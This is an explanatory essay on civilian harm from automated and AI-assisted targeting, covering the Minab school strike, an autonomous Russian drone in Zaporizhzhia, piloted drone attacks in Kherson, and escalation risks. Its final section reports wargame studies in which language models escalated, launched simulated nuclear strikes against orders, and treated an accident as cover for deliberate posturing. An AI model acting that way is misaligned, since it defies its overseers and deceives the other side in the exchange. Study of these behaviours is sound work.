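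The mission's step from negligence to recklessness is the least certain part of its reasoning, because it requires evidence of what people in the American military were thinking. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. It noted that credible civil society organisations thought the most likely explanation was failures of verification, including outdated intelligence. This explanation supports a finding of carelessness more directly than a finding that someone recognised the danger and went ahead. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

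A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne says the mission also found that the Americans had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts of an old database entry do not mention this. If the finding is correct, planners had two reasons to attack the building and would have needed to verify both the commander's presence and the building's use. Even if he was there, the rule of proportionality would still have required them to consider the children in a working school.

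The mission also found that a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which killed 22 civilians, was a war crime. Central Command denies carrying out that strike. The White House dismissed the whole report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council over what it calls anti-American and antisemitic rhetoric. Neither response addressed the evidence about the school.

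### Whether a mistake can be a war crime

American politicians have called the strike a mistake. Senator John Kennedy, quoted in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, apologised and said the United States would never do such a thing intentionally. Lawfare argues that a mistake in selecting the target does not excuse legal responsibility, because forces that fail to take the necessary measures, such as keeping their lists of protected sites current, may still violate international humanitarian law.

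Orenstein agrees, and separates three questions that public debate tends to merge: whether the strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible.

Orenstein considers the breach of the duty to take precautions the clearest. Verification was feasible because the target was fixed, the Americans could observe it, and unclassified satellite images showed that the site had changed. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reached the same conclusion about precautions. The breach of distinction is slightly harder to establish under the American reading of the law, which accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is military. Orenstein doubts that a belief based on records many years out of date could be reasonable.

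Orenstein disagrees with the mission on the second question. He judges the strike under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined but whose definitions influence its allies. The closest offence is "intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects", which requires intent and knowledge. In March it appeared that nobody in the targeting chain had known the building was a school, so he thought a prosecution for war crimes was unlikely to succeed. The mission chose a different offence, the indiscriminate attack, and accepted recklessness as sufficient, which is not the standard Orenstein finds in the Rome Statute. The mission's standard does have a precedent, since the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Kosovo also considered whether the crews at Djakovica had been reckless.

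An officer is negligent if he fails to notice that a record may be wrong when he should, and reckless if he notices and approves the target anyway. An old database entry on its own suggests negligence. The analyst's note and the bypassed warnings could suggest more than that, depending on what they contained and who read them. If officers were warned that this particular building was a school, that would support the mission and undermine the assumption behind Orenstein's conclusion. If they were warned only that many records were old, that would show that they knew of a general risk. If no decision-maker opened the analyst's note, it would not establish what they knew.

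Orenstein sees a better chance of prosecuting someone under American military law. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently or deliberately failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone intended to hit a school. But Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not reach a civilian analyst or a software supplier. It also requires a failure that prosecutors can tie to one person, and Orenstein describes the failure at Minab as systemic.

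In November, two other legal scholars, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), returned to the case in two articles. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* examines whether the available evidence establishes a violation of the law of war, and *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* addresses the accountability of the United States. Like Orenstein, they separate the violation from the question of who must answer for it, but their second article concentrates on the state, while Orenstein's most practical proposal is to court-martial individuals. The separation is useful because a government can owe an explanation and compensation even if no court could convict any of its officers. The mission's report and the accounts from CNN and Bloomberg had also changed the evidence between March and November.

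Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns against expecting quick answers from this body of law after an attack that kills civilians. His caution partly applies to Minab, because the dispute is over what officers knew, which outsiders cannot learn from satellite images. But it is a weaker reason for patience many months later, when the government that has the evidence has investigated and not published the results.

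### An unpublished inquiry and new checks

President Donald Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, although it is not known to have any. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026) reports that American officials knew within hours that the US military was responsible. PressTV is Iranian state media and has a strong motive to repeat such a claim, but it attributes the statement to officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. If those officials are right, the military probably knew it was responsible while the president was blaming Iran.

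The military's inquiry began in March. On 19 May Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that it had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June Trump cited the investigation when he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. On 19 June KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the inquiry was in its final stages. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress called on the Pentagon on 13 July to publish its findings. The Pentagon had still not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The president had therefore used the inquiry to defend the military while the public could not check its findings.

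The Pentagon had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence behind the strike. CNN reported in July that nobody had yet ordered it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Investigators in the main inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike, who could explain how they used the DIA's entry. Intelligence reviewers would have to find out why the agency kept that entry for so long and how many other schools or clinics it still lists as military sites. Until they do, officers may keep selecting targets from records with the same fault.

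Central Command has reportedly introduced new checks on targets that use more AI. This is reasonable to try, because software could compare thousands of old labels with recent satellite images much faster than people can, and flag changes such as a painted sports field or a new wall. But the new program has to use information that the first one did not have, because a program that relies on the same old label will repeat the same mistake. Its warnings also have to appear in the target database, unlike the analyst's note, and they have to hold up a strike until an officer has looked at the evidence, because officers could otherwise still skip them to save time.

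## Ukraine: an autonomous drone in Zaporizhzhia and piloted drones in Kherson

Small drones cause a large share of the deaths in Russia's war against Ukraine, which became a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Pilots still fly most of these drones by watching live video. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, drones under full human control remain far more common than partly autonomous ones and cause most battlefield wounds. Both armies are also testing drones whose software picks the target.

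On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that reportedly had no link to an operator killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. If Ukrainian investigators are right about how it worked, it was an autonomous weapon. In Kherson, another southern city, Russian pilots have hunted civilians with remotely piloted drones since 2024, seeing their victims on a screen before attacking.

### The strike on 6 July

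The Molniya is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of plywood and foam. Volunteers developed it in garages, and the Russian state then paid for mass production. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) cites reports that the drone initially cost about $300 and that Russia launched one version about 2,200 times in September 2025. The standard model needs an operator and a radio link.

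On 3 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned that Russia had begun using autonomous drones in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia (Levytska, 2026, *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*). Three days later, a drone killed three Ukrainians. Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for the New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using interviews with drone experts, Ukrainian officers and the forensic team. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was to find an exact aim point, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

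According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone crashed before reaching its destination. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

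The immediate cause was therefore that the drone failed to steer around a building. Nobody has reported that the software mistook a person or a house for a propane tank, and a human pilot can also fly a drone into a wall. Reaching the tanks would also have endangered people nearby, because the drone was carrying explosives and the tanks held flammable gas.

### What the wreckage showed

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the reasons investigators gave for thinking that the drones attacking the city were autonomous. Each supports part of the account.

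| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering by radio | A drone on a fibre-optic cable also sends no radio signals |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could analyse camera images on board | The computer might have been there only for navigation |
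| Stored images of the terrain | The drone could follow landmarks without a pilot | They do not show how it picked a target |
| Readable code naming the kinds of object to attack | The software searched for targets such as propane tanks | The news reports depend on officials' descriptions of the code |

The code is the most important item, because the other three would also fit a drone that flew to a set point and crashed. The fibre-optic explanation is unlikely, because none of the accounts mentions a cable and Beskrestnov described a fibre-optic Molniya as still in testing a few days after the strike, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026).

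It is less clear which drone each piece of evidence came from. Reporters photographed the computers inside two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed the model from those pictures. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article. Tom's Hardware says investigators read computers recovered from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider refers to computers found in other drones. The evidence that Russia was flying self-targeting Molniyas over the city is therefore stronger than the evidence that the drone in this attack was one of them. Ukrainian officials also have an interest in the finding, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* notes that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. Still, no one has offered a better explanation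 for a group of drones with cameras, computers and no radio link.

Even with a complete wreck, investigators could recover the camera's images from the last seconds only if the computer had stored them. They have not said whether the software had already found the tanks, or whether it had any safeguard that would have stopped the attack if people were standing beside the tanks.

### People chose the petrol station

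Before the flight, someone decided that propane tanks were worth attacking, trained software to recognise them, loaded images of the route and entered a petrol station as the destination. The software selected only which object at the station to hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert quoted by Kramer, calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

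A petrol station is normally a civilian site. It can become a lawful target if it fuels an army, but none of the accounts says that this one did. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had tested its autonomous drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations and on military recruitment centres, but they did not know why. Unlike the outdated record behind the Minab strike, the target profile in Zaporizhzhia correctly described a civilian object, so better image recognition would have made the drone more likely to hit it.

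The drone was also experimental, and its makers could have tested its navigation and recognition on a range with empty tanks. Flying it into a city exposed residents to the danger of its faults. Armies take much more care when an immature weapon might hit their own side. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that the Ukrainian company DevDroid makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically, but does not offer automatic firing because of concern about friendly fire.

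### Libya, Bakhmut and the claim to be first

Bondar told the New York Times that Zaporizhzhia would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. But she wrote in her own report from April that Russia kept using another drone, the V2U, "despite resulting civilian casualties". She described an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us detected a concentration of vehicles and civilians, left their planned route, circled and then attacked. An operator may have been in contact with the seven, because V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July still contained mobile-network modems. Those recovered in October and November had no modem.

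An older claim comes from Libya. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that either drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Tripoli the year before. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" (quoted in *Understanding Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025).

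The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, without establishing that anyone had used it in autonomous mode or that it had killed anybody. Many news reports nevertheless took this to mean that a machine had killed a person on its own for the first time. The drone's manufacturer, STM, said that it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. *Understanding Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which argues for regulation, also accepts that a first killing in Libya is uncertain. The panel had no published equivalent of the code that investigators say they read in Zaporizhzhia.

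A third claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, who told New Scientist that ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in about 2024 with no connection to anyone. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the attack a one-off test and treats the account as unconfirmed. If Kokhanovskyy is right, the drones' target profile included anything they found, so civilians were safe from them only if they were elsewhere.

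### How jamming leads to autonomy

A piloted attack drone uses radio to send video to its pilot and receive steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. The link is often weakest at the end of an attack, when the drone flies low and nears the jammers protecting the target. Both armies have responded by letting software handle the last stretch of flight.

The Kyiv Independent explains that in this "last-mile targeting," the pilot marks an object on the screen while the video link still works, and the drone keeps heading for that object if the link then fails. The standard Molniya works similarly. According to Bondar, its software follows a moving object that stands out from the background but does not distinguish a tank from a bus. It will therefore follow a vehicle that the pilot marked by mistake.

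A calculation with invented numbers shows why armies want this. Let q be the chance that the link survives to the end, and h the chance that a drone with a working link hits its target. An army then needs, on average:

launches per hit = 1 ÷ (q × h)

If q is 30% and h is 70%, 100 hits take about 476 launches. If last-mile targeting is as accurate as the pilot and removes the need for the link, 100 hits take about 143 launches. The army uses fewer drones, and its crews make fewer trips to launch sites where the enemy may find them.

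Last-mile targeting reduces human oversight relatively little, because a person has seen and chosen the target and loses only the ability to break off the attack in the final seconds. A drone without any link reduces it much more, because nobody looks at the target before the attack. Detectors that pick up the radio signals of approaching drones also can't warn people about a drone that sends none. "A UAV detector no longer saves you," Beskrestnov wrote in his warning, quoted by Levytska.

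Drones can resist jamming without full autonomy. A fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone carries video and commands that no jammer can reach, so a pilot can stay in control until impact. However, the cable adds weight, and Bondar says it reduces the drone's explosive load and flying time. A military that chooses autonomy instead of fibre therefore gains a lighter or longer-flying drone but loses a person's last look at the target.

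### Operators' lives and Ukraine's case

Drone pilots have become prime targets. Russia reportedly set up a unit called Rubicon to find and attack Ukrainian operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister and later its defence minister, told the outlet that he wanted operators to be able to fly battlefield drones from any city in the country, with autonomy as the next stage. Kramer's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (2026) describes two soldiers in a Kyiv café asking for a photograph with Fedorov, who was trying to take soldiers off the front.

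Fedorov's first goal would protect operators while keeping them involved in the decision. As long as the link to the drone holds, a pilot in Lviv is as safe from a Russian mortar as the owner of an autonomous drone would be. Autonomy saves additional lives only where the link fails and a crew would otherwise have to move closer or launch again.

Ukraine has a stronger argument for using autonomous drones than an ordinary army that wants to protect its crews, because it is defending itself against a larger invader and soldiers who survive can keep Russian forces away from towns. If the drones help hold the front, they may protect more Ukrainian civilians than they endanger. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company Odd Systems makes attack drones, argues that Russia and China accept no equivalent restraints and that "We could literally regulate ourselves to death" (DroneXL, 2026). Andrew Hoskins, a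 professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a state facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has. He also called human approval an illusion, because operators face constant pressure to defer to the machine.

Necessity is a good reason to use autonomous weapons against Russian armour in a field without residents, but a weaker one near civilians. Ukraine's defence ministry has not accepted necessity as a reason to use them near civilians either. Its rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target at the final stage. Fedorov said Ukraine has nevertheless tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests.

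Odd Systems is testing drones that attack objects matching a stored database, but only inside a set zone. This limit is meant to protect civilians and the soldier who launched the drone. It should work well for the soldier, because he knows where he is, but it protects civilians only if the people who draw the zone know that no civilians are in it, and if none arrive before the drone does.

Ihor Matviyuk runs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones and uses them at the front. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) asked him about the bombing of the school in Minab. He had no inside knowledge, but thought the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. He said his company leaves the final command to an operator "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian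 drone company Livingstone spoke to said the same.

Matviyuk also said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets, because most are camouflaged. He would use it in a large offensive, where vehicles move in the open. His figure measures how often the software misses military targets, not how often it would attack a civilian car after mistaking it for one. The rate of these false positives could be high or low regardless of how many military targets the software finds.

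The Air Force Times version of the article adds Pentagon data from 2024 on Maven, the American targeting system. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to show what the best software can do now, but they show that a commander needs results from the conditions in which the weapon will fly, since a good average can hide very poor performance in bad weather.

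### Kherson: pilots who could see their victims

Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, when Russian forces withdrew across the Dnipro river. Russian pilots could still reach the city's streets from the opposite bank with small quadcopters that drop grenades or explode on impact. A pilot watching the video could see someone walking or cycling, follow them and decide when to attack.

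For a May 2025 report on these attacks, the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine interviewed about 90 residents and studied more than 300 publicly available videos. It found that since July 2024, Russian drone units had attacked civilians along more than 100 kilometres of the river's right bank, in Kherson and 16 other places. Citing official figures, it reported that the attacks had killed almost 150 civilians and injured hundreds. The drones hit ambulances as well as people on foot, in cars and on buses. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the crime against humanity of murder and the war crime of attacking civilians. In October 2025, it extended its findings to two neighbouring provinces and added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks were driving people from their homes. Russia denies that it targets civilians.

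Human Rights Watch investigated two of the worst-hit areas, the Dniprovskyi district and the nearby settlement of Antonivka. It interviewed 36 people and reviewed 83 videos that Russian military-linked channels had posted on Telegram. In *Hunted From Above* (June 2025), it documented at least 45 deliberate drone attacks on civilians or civilian objects. According to the city authorities, drones killed about 30 people and injured nearly 500 in and around Kherson between May and December 2024. These figures are lower than the UN commission's mainly because they cover a smaller area and a shorter period.

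The videos are unusually direct evidence. The pilots in Kherson could see clearly what people were doing, unlike the NATO crews over Djakovica. The pilots sometimes followed people before attacking them, and their side then published the footage. Error might explain a single attack, but it cannot explain a pattern like this.

These pilots had time, information and the ability to break off an attack, so human control was complete. That control did not protect civilians, because the pilots, or the commanders who directed them, wanted to hit civilians. The Kyiv Independent describes Kherson as the place where Russia first practised such attacks at scale, and reports that fibre-optic drones have since brought more Ukrainian settlements into range. The pilot controls these drones through a cable, so the jammers that had protected people on the ground do not work against them.

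Distance kept the pilots safe, but Kherson does not fit the usual pattern of risk transfer. In the attacks that the UN commission and Human Rights Watch describe, the pilots targeted civilians, and sparing those civilians would not have put Russian soldiers at greater risk.

### Arkin's case for machines

The use of piloted drones in Kherson might suggest that the danger to civilians comes from the pilot. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could treat civilians better than soldiers do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he draws on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. Fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted to mistreating them, for example by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily.

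Arkin argues, in part, that a robot feels neither fear for itself nor a desire for revenge, and that it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It should also be less prone to the "scenario fulfillment" that Navy specialists suspected on the USS Vincennes. A robot working beside soldiers could also record and report their crimes, which might discourage soldiers from committing them.

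He also proposed a design. A program that he calls an ethical governor stands between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. It applies two tests:

1. The attack must not break any prohibition taken from the laws of war or the rules of engagement.
2. An order or rule must positively require the attack.

If either test fails, the weapon does not fire. If both pass, the program searches for the weapon and firing position that will do the least harm to civilians while still completing the mission. Arkin thinks robots could outperform soldiers in certain narrow situations, though he does not claim they would be perfect. He has supported a moratorium on their use until they can outperform soldiers in those situations.

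The United States made a broader case in a 2018 paper for UN talks, *Humanitarian Benefits of Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It describes five ways in which autonomy could spare civilians:

- Munitions could destroy or disable themselves if they miss, and so leave fewer unexploded bombs.
- Software could make commanders more aware of where civilians are.
- Better modelling could predict the effects of an attack.
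- Automatic identification and guidance could make strikes more accurate.
- Machines could take the first risk in a dangerous place, so that soldiers would have less need to fire at once in self-defence.

Only some of these benefits require a weapon that selects targets by itself. Software can warn a commander about civilians without making any decisions, and a bomb can disarm itself after a miss without having chosen its target. The self-defence argument applies equally to a piloted robot.

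The strongest argument for autonomous weapons compares them with the weapons that armies use most carelessly. Kramer reports that some experts think future weapons should be required to carry AI, because an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. A patient soldier may be better than any current software at recognising a family in a car. But replacing shells with weapons that can turn away from a school bus could save many lives, even if those weapons sometimes fail.

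### Fear, malice and the target profile

Arkin's argument is strongest for harm caused by fear. An uncrewed vessel in the place of the Vincennes could have waited longer before firing. The argument also applies to harm caused by a soldier's private anger, when his army wants him to obey the law. If a commander sets a drone's target profile to tanks and artillery, a soldier's anger over losing a friend that morning will not make the drone pursue a cyclist.

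Removing the pilots' anger would not have been enough to protect civilians in Kherson. The UN commission found that the attacks were widespread and systematic, which suggests that the people who organised the units were responsible as well as individual pilots. Those organisers could give an autonomous drone the target profile "person" or "car" and send it over the same streets, where it would attack civilians as they intended. In another 2018 paper, the United States said that machines should help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This protects civilians only when those intentions are lawful, and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows how easily a user can load a civilian target into a weapon. Some states and the ICRC want to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly to prevent the use of such profiles.

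Pilots can also refuse to attack civilians. Nobody knows how many Russian pilots did so in Kherson, because a refusal leaves no explosion and no video to post on Telegram. Even a few refusals would have saved people whom an autonomous drone following the same orders would have killed. But a drone that always followed orders would also prevent an angry pilot from breaking lawful ones. Which effect matters more depends on whether the danger to civilians comes mainly from undisciplined soldiers or from their commanders.

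Arkin's governor also depends on the intentions of the state that uses it. A state that wants to obey the law could install it, test it and publish the results, but one that wants to attack civilians would leave it out or change its prohibitions. A manufacturer could try to prevent such changes, but the drones in Zaporizhzhia ran on an ordinary commercial computer that users can write their own software for.

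AI could be limited to cancelling attacks that a person has chosen. If the software mistook a tank for a bus, the army would lose a shot. The opposite mistake would leave the person's decision in place, so civilians would be no worse off than without the software, unless the person relied on it and checked less carefully. This would bring much of the benefit that supporters of AI weapons expect from target recognition, with less danger from its errors.

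Even that would probably not have saved the three people in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone hit a building before it reached the place where it was supposed to recognise a target. A fuse that stayed safe until the software had confirmed the target might have saved them. The Molniya that Ukraine shot down a few days later had a circuit with nearly the opposite purpose. According to Euromaidan Press, it sets off the explosive when somebody opens the top cover, so that nobody can examine the drone.

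## How one misclassification can lead to escalation

A misclassification can escalate a conflict, making it more violent or causing it to spread. This can happen in seconds, through automated return fire, or over days and weeks, through a government's decision to retaliate. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was unlikely to widen the war, because Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting for years, but a similar error between two armed, tense states at peace could start a war.

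### A fast route and a slow route

Suppose two rival navies patrol a strait with uncrewed boats that can return fire automatically.

1. A boat from the first navy classifies a harmless radar signal as an attack and fires. An operator could have checked the signal against a camera or a second radar.
2. A boat from the second navy detects the shot and fires back. An officer could have held fire, because one shot from one boat may well be a mistake.
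3. Other boats from the first navy classify the reply as an attack and join in. Their commander could order them to stop, if the radio link works and he understands what is happening.
4. The two governments learn that their navies are fighting. Their leaders can still agree to stop, but sailors may already be dead.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls this kind of danger a "flash war". Only the first boat misclassifies what it detects. The others detect real gunfire, so better sensors on those boats would not stop the exchange.

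The slow route has people deciding at every step after the first:

1. A weapon kills another country's civilians by mistake. Better checks before the attack could have prevented this.
2. The government responsible denies it or says nothing. It could admit the mistake and release its evidence.
3. The victims' government concludes that the attack was deliberate. It could wait for an investigation.
4. It retaliates. Its leader could choose a response that kills nobody.

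Governments have often stopped at the third or fourth step. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board died, including a member of the US Congress, but the United States did not respond with force. The shootdowns of Iran Air 655 and Flight PS752 also led to demands for compensation rather than war. These few cases suggest that the slow route requires another cause besides civilian deaths, such as a government that already wants to fight or a public that will not accept restraint. Even without retaliation, such deaths can make each side more willing to believe the next alarm.

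### Petrov's false alarm

Less than four weeks after the destruction of Flight 007, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow, monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

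Petrov later said he doubted the alarm because he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, because ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and because he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He therefore had evidence from outside the system that raised the alarm. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 largely lacked such evidence. Petrov also had minutes to decide, while a boat under fire may have seconds.

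He stopped the false alarm at the first step, before anyone had to decide whether to respond. Popular accounts often say that he prevented a nuclear war, but he could not launch missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported the alarm as a real attack.

### Rare errors and shared software

An error that is very unlikely in one encounter can become likely over many. Let p be the chance that a weapon wrongly attacks in a single encounter, and n the number of encounters. If the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, then:

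chance of at least one wrongful attack = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a weapon that makes this error once in 1,000 encounters, the results are:

| Encounters | Chance of at least one wrongful attack |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The chance of at least one error in 1,000 encounters is below 100%, because some sets of 1,000 would include two or more errors and others none. The chance would fall to 10% if the weapon made the error only about once in 9,500 encounters.

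Copies of the same software share the same flaws, so they tend to fail together. If an unusual reflection off the sea makes one boat fire, it will probably make every boat that detects the same reflection fire. Scharre warns that a software error, a hacker, unfamiliar surroundings or an enemy who has learned how to provoke the weapons could make large numbers of them fail at once. Human crews make mistakes too, but their judgments vary more, as when the crews of the Vincennes and the Sides judged the same airliner differently.

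Suppose a navy has 1,000 boats, each boat has one encounter a day, and each encounter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a wrongful attack. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one boat fires wrongly on a given day, and when that happens, usually only one or two do. If instead all the boats share one flaw that is triggered on one day in 1,000, the chance of any wrongful attack on a given day falls to 0.1%, but when it happens, all 1,000 boats fire. Both cases average one wrongful attack per day.

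The shared flaw carries a much greater risk of escalation. An officer on the other side could dismiss a single shot as a mistake, much as Petrov dismissed a warning of five missiles, but would have little reason to dismiss 1,000 shots at once, because they would look like a planned attack. Real fleets would fall between these extremes, since boats in different places meet different conditions. Testing each boat separately would not remove the danger, because every boat could pass and still share a flaw that the test did not trigger.

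### RAND's wargame

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame, in which players make decisions for the sides in an invented conflict. The game included artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, and their speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve. A government that lets its weapons fire without approval makes its threat to hit back more believable, but it also removes the officer who could hold fire at the second step of the fast route. The researchers expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that one side wants to calm a crisis. They described the work as exploratory, and one wargame cannot show how often such escalation would happen. But the game suggests that governments might deliberately remove human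 checks during a crisis, when those checks are most needed.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are also considering using language models, the software behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence and propose responses. These models would affect the later steps of both routes, where officials decide what to do about a reported attack.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model controlled eight invented countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later in the game. In the situation that began without a conflict,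 nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, none of GPT-4's, and about 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers called the study a proof of concept.

Small changes to the set-up can greatly affect how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the game with one small model. Making its choices less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce escalation this much, a careless or aggressive instruction might increase it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military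 AI Risks*, a 2026 paper, describes a 2025 study of 12 later models in which better reasoning did not remove the danger and models launched simulated nuclear strikes against orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When a player made a nuclear move, from a show of force to a strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

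Payne's game also included accidents, so it comes closest of these studies to simulating a misclassification. The program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a limited nuclear move and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. Players did not always try to correct the impression an accident gave. One reasoned that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". A government may therefore have reason to doubt an apology for a stray shot.

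Time pressure also seemed to make escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an army that tested a model only in scenarios without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

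Later work found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios, in many versions, to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in 8% to 22%. The researchers asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others, so an official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different.

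Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games with at least one nuclear use. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it. The design of Payne's game may explain much of the rest, because his models played to win against opponents that retaliated.

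### What a game without real deaths can establish

A wargame can show that a sequence of events is possible and what reasons players give for their choices, but not how likely the sequence is in a real crisis. Payne's 95% is therefore not an estimate of the risk of nuclear war. Human players may take more risks in a game because nobody will die, and language models face no consequences. Payne suggests that fear of nuclear war may have helped restrain leaders since 1945, and that models may lack this restraint.

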